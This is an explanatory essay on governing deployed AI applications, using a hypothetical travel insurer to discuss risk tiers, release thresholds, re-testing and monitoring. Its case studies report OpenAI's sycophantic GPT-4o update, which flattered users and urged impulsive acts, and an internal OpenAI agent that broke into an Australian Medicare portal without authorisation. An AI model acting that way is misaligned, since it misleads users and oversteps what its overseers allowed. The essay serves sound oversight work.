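If a reviewer approves everything, a supervised application becomes unsupervised even though the software hasn't changed. Under the M-25-21 test, the draft is the principal basis for the decision if an employee presses "send" after two seconds, regardless of the written procedure, but not if the employee reads the file and decides. A high approval rate is possible in both cases, so the insurer needs to check whether employees catch planted errors. If they miss nearly all of them, the insurer should move the drafting aid to the high tier or fix the review, for example by giving each employee fewer letters.

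An agent can gradually move out of its tier as its permissions grow. Suppose the claims agent starts with a limit of 100 dollars per claim. After three good months the limit rises to 200 dollars, then to 400, and later the agent gets access to customers' email addresses to ask for missing receipts. Each change looks minor, so nobody orders a new assessment. By the end, the agent can pay four times as much per claim and has a new way to leak medical information.

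Morrison Foerster mentions reassessment when a material change occurs, but a series of small changes may never include one that looks material. For each proposed change, the insurer should compare the resulting permissions with those at the last full assessment, not last month's. Any new tool should also prompt a review, because permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can both read medical receipts and send email could leak the receipts, which it couldn't do by email with only one of those permissions. Microsoft says that assessments of a single model at a single moment work less well for agents, whose risk depends on how tools, permissions and memory combine over time.

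Many tables that combine likelihood with impact underrate rare but grave harm. In Hall and Atherton's example, "high" impact includes loss of life, and "low" likelihood means less than once a year but more than once a decade. Together they give the second-lowest of five tiers. An application expected to kill someone every two years would therefore count as low risk, and a company might give it only automated tests. Organisations can and should change the table, which Hall and Atherton adapted from a NIST guide and offer as an example.

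For example, a traveller abroad with chest pains might ask the website chatbot whether the policy covers a hospital visit, and the chatbot might tell them to get approval from the claims office in the morning. If this happens once in 10 million conversations, the insurer would need about 30 million trials without a failure to establish a rate that low, so making a general test somewhat larger would waste money. The insurer would do better to write a few hundred prompts about emergencies, have a doctor read the answers, and give the chatbot a fixed reply that tells people to seek help first. The harm is severe enough to justify this work even if nobody can estimate how likely it is.

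### Before or after counting the controls

Organisations and existing schemes differ on whether an application's tier should take its controls into account. Under M-25-21, a system can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. The OCC lets a bank consider human oversight when classifying a use, and some of Hall and Atherton's tiering questions ask whether standard privacy and security controls are in place.

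The case for ignoring controls when assigning a tier is that counting them can become circular. Suppose an insurer puts a drafting aid in a low tier because it has a filter and a human reviewer. The low tier requires little testing, so nobody finds out whether the filter and the reviewer work. Only a test with planted errors would reveal that the two tend to miss the same faulty drafts, and a low tier might not require that test.

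On the other hand, a rule that ignores controls gives teams less reason to add them. A team that limits its agent to $50 per claim would face the same reviews as a team that lets its agent pay any amount. It is also hard to define an application without controls. If the insurer removed the chatbot's instructions, documents and access limits, it would be assessing a product it never intended to release.

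Canada's questionnaire scores a system's impact and its safeguards separately. Strong safeguards take 15% off the impact score, which can lower a system by one level at most. A system that scores 55% on impact would drop from Level III to Level II, but one that scores 75% would stay at Level III even with strong safeguards. The 15% figure looks arbitrary, but it rewards safeguards without letting a department use them to justify moving a system from the top level to the bottom.

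A better rule for the insurer would depend on the type of control. Limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model, such as a payment cap or the lack of a connection to the mail system, should count toward the tier from the start, because they define what the deployment can do and the security team can check them in an afternoon. If an administrator later removes one, the tier has to change. Filters and human reviewers should count only after the insurer has measured how much they miss, because their failures are common and hard to see.

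Under this rule, the 10,000-dollar cap counts in the claims agent's favour but is too high to move the agent out of the high tier. A cap of 500 dollars a day, together with restricted access to medical receipts, would probably move it to a lower tier.

### Fixed tiers or case-by-case judgement

Fixed tiers are quick to apply and predictable. A product team can find out on the first day that its application will need a field test and plan for it. Tiers also make it harder for a persuasive manager to negotiate a lighter review the week before a launch. A company with hundreds of applications can't discuss each one at length, and trying to would leave reviewers less time for the dangerous ones.

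Grouping deployments into tiers means treating different deployments as if they were the same. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives an example from finance in the early 2000s, when the market and regulators for a time treated everything rated AAA as low-risk. The rating covered both the debt of sound companies and complicated securities built from mortgages, which had very different risks. An organisation could make the same mistake with labels such as "chatbots" or "internal tools", especially if managers see only the label.

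Tiers can also be based on the wrong feature. In *9 seconds*, mhsu2112 argues that banks should manage the risk of outside agents according to how autonomous they are, not how the supplier is labeled. A familiar supplier of office software may now sell an agent that can send money, and a bank that still classifies it as office software will check the wrong things. Teams can also game the thresholds. If handling claims above 500 dollars puts an agent in a higher tier, some team will propose a limit of 499 dollars to avoid the extra scrutiny.

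Case-by-case judgement avoids these problems if the reviewers are experienced, independent and not in a hurry. The OCC can tell its examiners to use their judgement because examining banks is their profession and they don't profit from a bank's new product. In an ordinary company, the reviewer may report to the person who wants the release. Two reviewers may also reach different conclusions about the same application, so a team may face more scrutiny only because it was assigned the stricter one.

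Most organisations should use fixed tiers to set the minimum scrutiny and let reviewers add more at their judgement. Any reviewer could raise a deployment's tier, but lowering it would require a written reason from someone who gains nothing from the release. Microsoft similarly assigns standard requirements by questionnaire and sends sensitive cases to specialists.

This arrangement is biased towards too much scrutiny, since raising an application's tier is easier than lowering it. Over time the high tier may fill up with harmless applications, and its reviews will become hurried. To limit this, the insurer could check once a year whether applications whose high-tier reviews found nothing serious still belong in that tier. It should also have somebody outside the product teams reassess a random tenth of the low-tier applications, because a dangerous application put there by mistake will get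 too little testing to reveal the error.

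## From test results to a release decision

The insurer puts its website chatbot in its highest risk tier, so testing it takes thousands of prompts and a lot of expert reading. The tests give the insurer a defect rate and a file of bad answers. The product team wants a launch date, and somebody has to decide whether the result is good enough to release the chatbot.

An organisation can settle part of this question beforehand by setting a release threshold, a test result that an application must meet before release. If the release threshold for hateful answers is 2%, for example, no more than 20 of 1,000 test answers may fail. This threshold is separate from the severity threshold, which applies to a single answer.

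### Setting the threshold

IMDA says no universal baseline fits every application, because a medical diagnosis tool has to be more accurate than a chatbot for general enquiries. Each organisation therefore has to choose its own threshold, and IMDA recommends doing so before testing. This makes people think about which failures they could accept, and it stops them from choosing a threshold to fit the score. They can still adjust it afterwards if the evidence justifies a change, for example by tightening it if the failures are worse than expected or relaxing it if another control catches them. IMDA wants the reasons for any change in writing, so that nobody quietly lowers the threshold to get a pass.

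The most direct method is to start from how much harm the organisation can tolerate. The insurer might decide that customers should see no more than five hateful answers a month, then work out what test result would keep the number that low. The limit of five is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, so it cannot come from a test.

For some harms, the tolerable number of failures is zero. IMDA calls these thresholds "hard gates" and reserves them for severe or irreversible harm, such as illegal content or dangerous answers about self-harm. A single failure on the test set blocks the release until the team has fixed it and tested again. The insurer could set a hard gate for answers that invent flood cover.

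Passing a hard gate doesn't mean that the harm will never happen, as IMDA acknowledges. A chatbot that answers all 300 flood questions correctly in a test could still have a failure rate of about 1%. If customers ask 3,000 questions about floods each month, it could give up to 30 misleading answers.

A second method is to compare the application with the current process. Suppose underwriters read 1,000 old replies from the insurer's staffed chat service and find that 15 misstate the customer's cover. The insurer could require the chatbot to do at least as well on the same questions, with the same underwriters marking both sets of answers without knowing which is which. However, a chatbot that is available all night may attract three times as many questions, and at the same error rate it would mislead three times as many people. The comparison also sets a very strict standard for hateful answers,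 since employees almost never insult customers.

The third method is to compare the application with similar products, with the model it is built on or with its own previous version. Public rankings mostly cover models rather than applications, so the insurer will find few chatbots to compare with its own. Comparison with similar products can show that a product is unusually bad, but it can't show that the product is safe, because all the products on the market may be unsafe.

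Comparing each version only with the previous one can also miss a gradual decline. If one version fails 4% of 1,000 prompts and the next fails 5%, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the insurer might approve the update. Five such updates in a row would raise the failure rate from 4% to 9%. The insurer should therefore also compare each version with a fixed reference, such as the first version it released.

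Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default threshold of 95% safe answers on a set of 1,600 prompts. According to IMDA, the reasoning is that most users are harmless and no application can resist every inventive attack. An application could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. If the prompts were divided equally among four topics and all 80 unsafe answers were on one topic, the application would fail 20% of the prompts on that topic.

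IMDA treats a pass as only a first indication. Even when a system is 99% accurate, the remaining 1% of its answers can be dangerous, so testers should read the failures and break the results down by topic. When using Litmus, they should investigate even a single piece of harmful advice, whatever the overall score.

### From a failure rate to a monthly estimate

The chatbot's corrected failure rate was 2.6% with the output filter off, and the insurer assumes that the filter misses 10% of unsafe answers. Suppose the chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month, and 1 in 200 of them resembles the hostile test prompts. The number of unsafe answers that customers see each month is then:

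**100,000 × 1/200 × 2.6% × 10% = 1.3**

If 1 conversation in 20 is hostile, the number is 13. The table also shows what release threshold would keep the total at five if the test is run with the filter off.

| Share of hostile conversations | Hostile conversations a month | Unsafe answers customers see | Threshold needed for a limit of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 500 | 1.3 | 10% |
| 1 in 50 | 2,000 | 5.2 | 2.5% |
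| 1 in 20 | 5,000 | 13 | 1% |

With a result of 2.6%, the chatbot passes easily in the first row, narrowly fails in the second and fails badly in the third. The evaluation did not measure the share of hostile conversations, so the insurer can't tell from it which row is right. The decision depends on whether that share is above or below about 1 in 52.

The size of the test matters less here. The interval for the observed rate is wide, 2% to 8%, because it allows for the similarity of prompts from the same template. Even so, if 1 conversation in 200 is hostile, the insurer can expect at most about four unsafe answers a month. Testing another 10,000 prompts would narrow the interval but would not help the insurer estimate the share of conversations that are hostile.

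Records from the staffed chat service offer a starting point for estimating the share of provocative messages, but people may be more willing to provoke a machine than a person. The share could also jump after somebody posts a funny screenshot. Reporting only "1.3 a month" to the board would hide this uncertainty, so the board should see the whole table.

### Release, limited release, more controls or refusal

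The insurer can release the chatbot to everyone, release it to a limited group, add controls and test again, or refuse to release it. Full release makes sense if the chatbot meets its thresholds and would still meet them under less favourable assumptions, but the insurer can't yet say this about hateful answers.

The insurer could use a limited release to measure the share of conversations that are hostile. If it offers the chatbot to a random 5% of website visitors, it will have about 5,000 conversations in a month. Around 25 of them will be hostile if the share is 1 in 200, and around 250 if it is 1 in 20, so one month is enough to tell the two apart. Even in the worse case, the insurer would expect fewer than one unsafe answer to reach a customer. It has to choose the visitors at random, because loyal customers who accept an invitation will probably be more polite than the public.

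A limited release still exposes real people to the application's mistakes, so it is a poor way to discover failures that could ruin or injure someone. Those failures call for more controls before even a limited release. Additional controls sometimes help a great deal. In tests described in Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), Phi-4, a small model that accepts speech, inferred sensitive attributes from the user's voice in 27% of prompts, most often personality or country of origin. Instructing the model not to do so cut the figure to 0.4%.

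Refusing release is the right decision if no affordable control reduces the harm to a tolerable level. But it leaves customers waiting for employees, who also make mistakes. Some refusals don't depend on test results. For example, Microsoft's rules for deploying other companies' AI applications forbid certain restricted uses outright.

Unless the insurer refuses, a named person or committee has to accept the residual risk. For a high-tier application, that is the executive committee. Testers should not make the decision, because they have no authority over the business and can't pay for the harm. Neither should the product manager, who has too much to gain from a launch.

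The committee can accept losses on the insurer's behalf, but it can't accept them for a customer who believes the chatbot's false statement about flood cover. It could promise that the insurer will honour whatever the chatbot tells customers about their policies. The insurer would then pay for most of the harm the committee had accepted, and the committee would have a good reason to ask how often the chatbot is wrong.

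The record of the decision should include the version and settings tested, the results for each topic, and the thresholds with any changes made to them. It should also list known faults, objections from testers, the conditions of release, the person or committee that approved it, and the date when the approval expires. The assumptions matter as much as the results, and recording them (for example, "1 in 200 conversations is hostile") lets somebody check them later.

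### Microsoft's release review

Before releasing a generative AI product, Microsoft's product teams submit their risk management plans to experts elsewhere in the company, who can add recommendations and requirements. Microsoft has also added quality checks on the questionnaire that sets a product's initial requirements, which is sensible because the team that fills it in has an interest in the answers.

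Reviews of sensitive uses often lead to requirements beyond the company's general rules. One such review covered Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of radiology reports. The feature is off by default, and a radiologist must review and approve each draft before it can enter a patient's record.

Microsoft first released Smart Impression to just over 100 radiologists, who produced 40,000 reports with it. The team interviewed users, visited three sites and improved the model before releasing it more widely. By the end of the public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits.

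Those figures show that radiologists found the drafts useful. They are weaker evidence of safety, because a busy radiologist may also accept a wrong draft. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, many physicians did this with faulty replies to patients. A second radiologist could reread a random sample of the accepted drafts to find out how many are wrong.

Reviewers also have to trade one kind of error for another. Microsoft's image model MAI-Image-1 sometimes added children when the user hadn't asked for them, for example when the prompt was about people on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless images. For the next version, staff looked through more than 2,000 images, found very few that were potentially harmful and rated the risk as low.

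In these accounts, Microsoft doesn't give the numerical thresholds or name the people who accepted the remaining risk. An outsider can learn what the reviewers looked at, but not how bad a result had to be to stop a release.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw it within days, although it had passed most of the company's checks. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

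The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The automated tests before release generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of people who still have the old one. The users seemed to like the new version. But this result was not fully independent of the training, because the trial's measures included user ratings, which had also helped to train the model. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, that bias affects both the training and the trial.

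Before each launch, OpenAI's staff talk to the new model in what they call "vibe checks", and some expert testers said that this update felt slightly off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. However, in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that three employees told them the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the update's sycophancy.

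OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its written guidelines for the model discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the guidelines had an entire section on it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, so they were poorly suited to catching harm to people who only wanted advice. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch.

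The company therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few experts' unease. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, add that users in the trial were also more likely to return to this version every day.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

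The previous version had problems too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to the journalists, those included the one OpenAI had just restored. A rule that each version must be no worse than the last would have been a weak safeguard here.

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception or false statements as reasons to block the launch. It committed to blocking a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

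For a product this popular, even a rare problem can affect many people. After August 2025, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, and it dates from after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default. OpenAI had no such estimate to consider when it approved the April update, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

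### Automatic gates or judgement

An automatic gate blocks a release whenever a test result misses its threshold. Its main advantage is that it makes commercial pressure visible. If a chatbot has a failure rate of 2.6% and the threshold is 2%, a manager who wants to launch it has to ask someone to change the threshold, and the request leaves a record.

Commercial pressure can be strong. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told OpenAI's staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A tester who can only say that a model feels wrong will struggle against a target like that. When OpenAI announced a pause in August 2026, its former board member Helen Toner argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than wait for a fixed period. Axios'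 *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) objected that nothing guarantees companies will take that time.

Gates also encourage teams to focus on raising the score. If the product team can see the 40 prompts that failed, it can add an instruction for each one, and the chatbot will pass without becoming much safer. The insurer can guard against this by keeping a few hundred prompts secret from the team and basing the release decision only on those.

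A team can also pass by repeating the test. Suppose a chatbot passes if it fails on at most 2% of 500 prompts, and its true failure rate is 3%. It has about a one-in-nine chance of passing by luck. If the team can run five tests with new prompts and submit the best result, the chance rises to 46%. The insurer should therefore limit the number of attempts or pool the results from all of them.

A reviewer using judgement can consider evidence that a gate leaves out. Reading the failures may reveal that a chatbot with an excellent score told a traveller with chest pains to wait until morning. But the reviewer can also excuse a bad result, for example by saying that no real customer would type such prompts. This may be true, so it is a convenient argument for someone who wants to launch.

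The GPT-4o case is evidence against relying on release gates or human judgement alone. A gate could not have stopped the update without a test for sycophancy, and the people who had doubts could not block the launch. Under its revised process, OpenAI can block a release because of such doubts, which is an improvement as long as the company listens to them when it is in a hurry.

The insurer could let judgement block a release that has passed every gate, but not approve one that has failed. Only the executive committee could override a failed gate, with written reasons and an expiry date, and nobody could override a hard gate. This would cause delays, since testers will sometimes object over matters of taste. To limit them, an objection could pause the launch for two weeks while the team builds a test for the suspected fault. OpenAI was already working on tests for sycophancy when it released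 the update.

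## Monitoring and re-testing after release

The executive committee's approval of the website chatbot has an expiry date because the test results it is based on will go out of date. Those results describe how one version of the chatbot answered one set of prompts in one week. After release, the insurer has to know when to repeat its tests. It also needs monitoring, which measures how an application behaves in use and what effects it has.

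### Why a result expires

The developer may replace the model or run it differently. The insurer's staff edit the chatbot's instructions, update the policy documents and connect new tools. Any of these changes can alter the chatbot's answers.

The chatbot can also do more harm even if its software stays the same. After a storm, for example, far more customers may ask about floods. Someone may also post a new attack online that earlier tests did not include.

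IMDA describes pre-release tests as a snapshot and recommends re-testing on three occasions. For a scheduled review, a small selection of the original prompts is enough. If users raise topics that the tests missed, the organisation should add those topics to the tests. After a significant change, such as a new model, new instructions or a new feature, it should repeat the original tests. IMDA recommends rerunning the full set even after an edit to the instructions, because correcting one kind of failure can cause another.

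The table applies this advice to the insurer. The sizes are illustrative.

| What changes | Example | Minimum re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer withdraws the old version | Full set, plus human red teaming for high-tier applications |
| Instructions | A new sentence about tone | Full set |
| Data | The home policy drops cover for basements | Every prompt on that topic, with new correct answers, and 100 others |
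| Tools or permissions | The claims agent can now send email | Full set, new attacks that use the tool, and a new look at the risk tier |
| Filter | The supplier updates it | Full set with the filter on, including harmless prompts |
| LLM judge | Microsoft changes the model behind it | No new answers; the new judge regrades the stored ones |
| Users | The chatbot opens to Polish speakers | New prompts in Polish and a small field test |
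| Attackers | A jailbreak spreads online | About 50 versions of that attack, within days |
| Nothing that anyone knows of | Monthly check | 100 fixed prompts |

With only 100 prompts, the monthly check could easily miss a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%, though a jump to 20% would be obvious. The full re-tests that each risk tier requires are meant to catch slower declines in safety.

Most rows of the table only help if somebody knows about the change, and a supplier may not know that it has broken something.

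### Three faults that Anthropic's tests missed

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models.

The first fault began on August 5 and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got several bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

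The other two faults began in late August. One occasionally caused Claude to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code. The other came from a change to how Claude picks each next word, which exposed a bug that sometimes removed the most likely word from consideration.

Anthropic was already running benchmarks and safety evaluations, making spot checks and releasing changes to small groups first. These missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August, when complaints had become frequent and persistent. Its privacy rules then slowed the investigation because they limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not reported. Anthropic fixed the routing on September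 4 and reversed the other two changes between September 2 and 12.

This is the company's own account, and the faults made answers worse rather than dangerous. But users noticed a problem that a well-equipped developer's tests had missed. A business that had built a chatbot on Sonnet 4 would have seen the same model name throughout and had no reason to re-test it.

Anthropic's remedies include more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. The insurer could do this on a small scale by sending 50 fixed prompts to its live chatbot every night. If a fault affects 16% of requests at random, it will almost certainly affect at least one of the 50. At 0.8%, the chance is only about one in three, and the affected answer may still look fine. Nightly prompts would have caught the fault at its worst but could easily have missed it for the first few days,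 so the insurer also needs to look at real conversations.

### NIST's survey of monitoring

There is no established method for doing this. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, surveyed the field for NIST. Their report, NIST AI 800-4, came out in March 2026 and draws on 87 papers and three workshops, the largest of which had 157 attendees. It sorts monitoring into six kinds:

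| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does the chatbot still describe flood cover correctly? |
| Operational | Whether the service is steady | Does it answer within a few seconds after a storm? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do claims employees still catch planted errors? |
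| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Are claimants hiding instructions in receipts? |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Do refusal letters include the appeal deadline? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Are fewer households buying flood cover? |

An organisation that monitors only what its software records automatically will probably do well on the second kind and badly on the third and sixth. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them.

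Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they lack trusted standards for methods and tools, and that it is often unclear what to measure. The correct answers needed to check a live system's outputs tend to arrive late, be expensive or not exist. Organisations also struggle to set a baseline and to decide how much a result can change before someone has to act. Logs may be scattered across several systems, and companies have few good ways to share information about incidents.

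How often to monitor is still an open question. One attendee asked whether "continuous" monitoring literally means continuous. NIST also lists the balance between automated and human-checked monitoring as unresolved. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes LLM judges as necessary but says they need careful design and human calibration. That suggests having the judge grade many conversations and people check enough of them to estimate how often it is wrong.

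Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published work but did not test whether any monitoring method reduces harm. Their literature search ended in June 2025, so it leaves out newer tools. The insurer can use the six kinds to find gaps in its plans, but it won't find a proven procedure among them.

### From live conversations back to the tests

The insurer has to decide which conversations to sample, because a random 1,000 of the chatbot's 100,000 monthly conversations would be nearly useless for finding hateful answers. If customers see an average of 1.3 hateful answers a month, the sample has about a 1% chance of containing one. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers would also produce about 20 false alarms.

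Sampling by risk makes more sense. Software can pick out the 500 or so hostile conversations, and the judge can grade all of them. Counting them also shows whether hostile conversations are still less than about 1 in 50 of the total, the level at which the insurer would exceed its limit for hateful answers.

To estimate the rate of false statements about cover, the insurer could read a random 500 of the 3,000 conversations about floods. It should also read every conversation that a customer reports, but count these in the failure rate only if they were in the random sample, because people mostly report bad answers.

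Customers need to know that employees may read what they write. Software can remove names and policy numbers first, but this doesn't make a conversation anonymous. Rao and colleagues note that the times and details of a person's activity can identify them without a name, and a message about a burst pipe in a small village might too. The insurer should therefore limit access to a few trained reviewers and set a date for deleting the samples.

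Suppose the chatbot answered all 300 flood questions correctly before release. The insurer now grades the 500 live conversations with the same judge, which compares each answer with the policy and flags 24. Underwriters read all 24 and confirm that ten would mislead the customer. They also read a random 200 of the 476 that passed and find no more misleading answers, although the judge could still have missed about seven among the 476.

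The live failure rate in the sample is therefore at least 2%, compared with 0% in the test. If the sample is typical, the chatbot misleads about 60 customers a month. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because if the two true rates were equal, all ten failures would fall in the live sample less than 1% of the time. Without the underwriters' reading, the judge's flags would have given a rate of 4.8%.

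The gap shows that the test overestimated how well the chatbot answers real flood questions, but not why. To find out, the insurer can send the original 300 prompts to the live chatbot. If it still answers them all correctly, customers' questions are probably harder than the invented ones. If it now fails some, the chatbot or something it depends on has changed. The insurer can also send the ten customers' questions to a stored copy of the released version. If that version fails on them too, the fault was already there at release.

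A low failure rate after release can be just as misleading. Customers see about one hateful answer in 77,000 conversations, while the chatbot failed on 2.6% of hostile prompts in the test. But most customers are polite, and the filter, which was off during the test, is now on. A fair comparison would use only hostile conversations and a test with the filter on. Even equal rates can hide a problem if the chatbot has improved on questions about luggage and got worse on questions about floods.

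Neither rate measures harm, since some of the ten customers may have phoned the insurer afterwards and got the right answer.

Suppose seven of the ten failures occurred because customers wrote "cellar" or "basement" rather than "flood", which led the search system to fetch the wrong part of the policy. The engineers correct the search system. The testers turn all ten questions into new test cases, replacing personal details and writing several wordings of each, and keep some of the wordings secret from the engineers. The chatbot then has to pass the new cases and the full original set.

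The following month, another sample of 500 contains two failures, down from ten. If the correction had done nothing, a drop at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time, so the correction probably helped. But the two remaining failures need the same treatment, and the insurer should not have let the chatbot keep answering flood questions for a month while it waited for the result.

### Handling an incident

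Sixty misled customers a month is an incident that needs a response before the next round of tests. Reports from customers and employees can prompt that response before any sample does. One of Rao and colleagues' attendees warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. A "report this answer" button is less intrusive and can include a request for permission to read the conversation, which would avoid part of the difficulty Anthropic's engineers had.

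Somebody then has to look for patterns. One complaint about flood cover is easy to miss among 200 about the chatbot's tone, and Anthropic's early reports looked like noise for the same reason. Severity levels help employees decide which reports can't wait:

| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The agent sends medical receipts to the wrong customers | The employee on duty switches it off at once; senior managers and those affected hear as soon as possible |
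| Serious | The chatbot invents flood cover | The owner blocks the topic or restores an earlier version the same day, then contacts customers |
| Minor | The chatbot is curt | The team corrects it in the next update |

When nobody yet knows how many people a fault has affected, the insurer should use the higher of two possible levels. Starting with the lower one could delay the response by a day, and the insurer can still lower the level later.

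Restoring an earlier version is less disruptive than switching an application off, but it works only if the earlier version lacks the fault. OpenAI's restored version of GPT-4o was also too sycophantic. Unless the insurer stores its documents separately from the software, restoring February's chatbot could also restore February's home policy, with its outdated flood cover. The model's developer may also have withdrawn the older model. For flood questions, the quickest safe step is probably to replace the chatbot's answers with the exact wording of the policy.

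The insurer also has to tell the people it misled. It can search its logs for flood questions and write to customers who had signed in, but it can't identify those who hadn't. A letter to every home policyholder would reach more of the people affected, though it would worry many who never used the chatbot.

A developer doesn't have to understand a fault completely before telling users about it. During the faults of 2025, Anthropic used a page of public status notices, *Model output quality* (2025), to tell users that it was investigating, name another affected model when engineers identified it, and promise a technical account.

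### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

OpenAI took much longer to report a more serious incident in 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so this was not a failure of a released product. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

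By August 12, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10 by emailing an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach a week after that.

Up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI had documented what its agent had done, and at least 29 passed afterwards. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, while shortening the second would only have required making someone responsible for contact and setting a deadline.

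*Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the late disclosure was more troubling than the hack. This seems right for this incident, because the data was not especially sensitive and the agency spent 12 weeks unaware of a weakness that others could have used. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the unauthorised access and for its response. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company accepted it should have done more to notify the government promptly.

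Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also reviewed the incident. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate, and that the government's own procedures, designed for malicious attacks, were poorly suited to this kind of incident. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the government accepted all the recommendations in November, but this did not create a reporting duty or set a start date.

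The insurer can set its own deadlines without waiting for a law. Its incident plan should name a contact at each important supplier, regulator and partner, with a phone number as well as an email address. If the claims agent sends a hospital's records to the wrong person, an employee should keep contacting the hospital until somebody there confirms receiving the message. The contract with the model's developer should require the developer to do the same for the insurer.

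### Objections to monitoring

Monitoring costs money for as long as an application runs. Rao and colleagues' attendees said that this cost may lead some organisations to avoid monitoring, and that human review and long agent tasks add to it. For the flood sample, the underwriters read 224 conversations a month, which takes about seven and a half hours at two minutes each. The insurer can spare that time for a high-tier chatbot, but not for every tool in the company. A low-tier application may need only a way for users to complain and an occasional check.

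A manager may also prefer not to monitor an application, because its failures then go unrecorded. The insurer can counter this by basing approval renewals on monitoring results, so that a product team with no data can't keep its application running.

The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. Customers tell a travel insurer about illnesses, pregnancies and deaths, and may not expect an employee to read about them. Claims employees may also resent planted errors, especially if managers use the results to discipline them. Removing names, deleting samples early and showing reviewers only totals protect people but make faults harder to find. If the insurer deletes every conversation after 30 days and there is a flood in June, it can't trace a customer whom the chatbot misled in March.

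A reasonable compromise is to keep full conversations only where the insurer may owe somebody a correction, such as those about cover, and delete the rest quickly. The insurer should use planted errors to judge the review process rather than individual employees. Some customers will still object, and they should be able to ask a person instead of the chatbot.

Some harms do not show up in the logs. If the chatbot tells a customer about flood cover that does not exist, the customer may end the conversation by thanking it. An employee who pastes a claim file into a personal chatbot account leaves nothing in the insurer's records. Rao and colleagues cite harm spread so thinly across thousands of people that no single case reveals it. For example, if the chatbot steers customers with foreign names towards slightly more expensive policies, each conversation may look normal.

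More logging won't solve this, so the insurer needs other checks. It can phone a sample of customers a week after they used the chatbot and ask what they think their policy covers. It can compare the prices different groups pay, and have investigators recheck a random sample of the claims the agent approved. When it refuses a flood claim, it can check whether the customer had asked the chatbot about cover. That last check may come years too late for the first few customers, which is a reason to start the phone calls in the first month.
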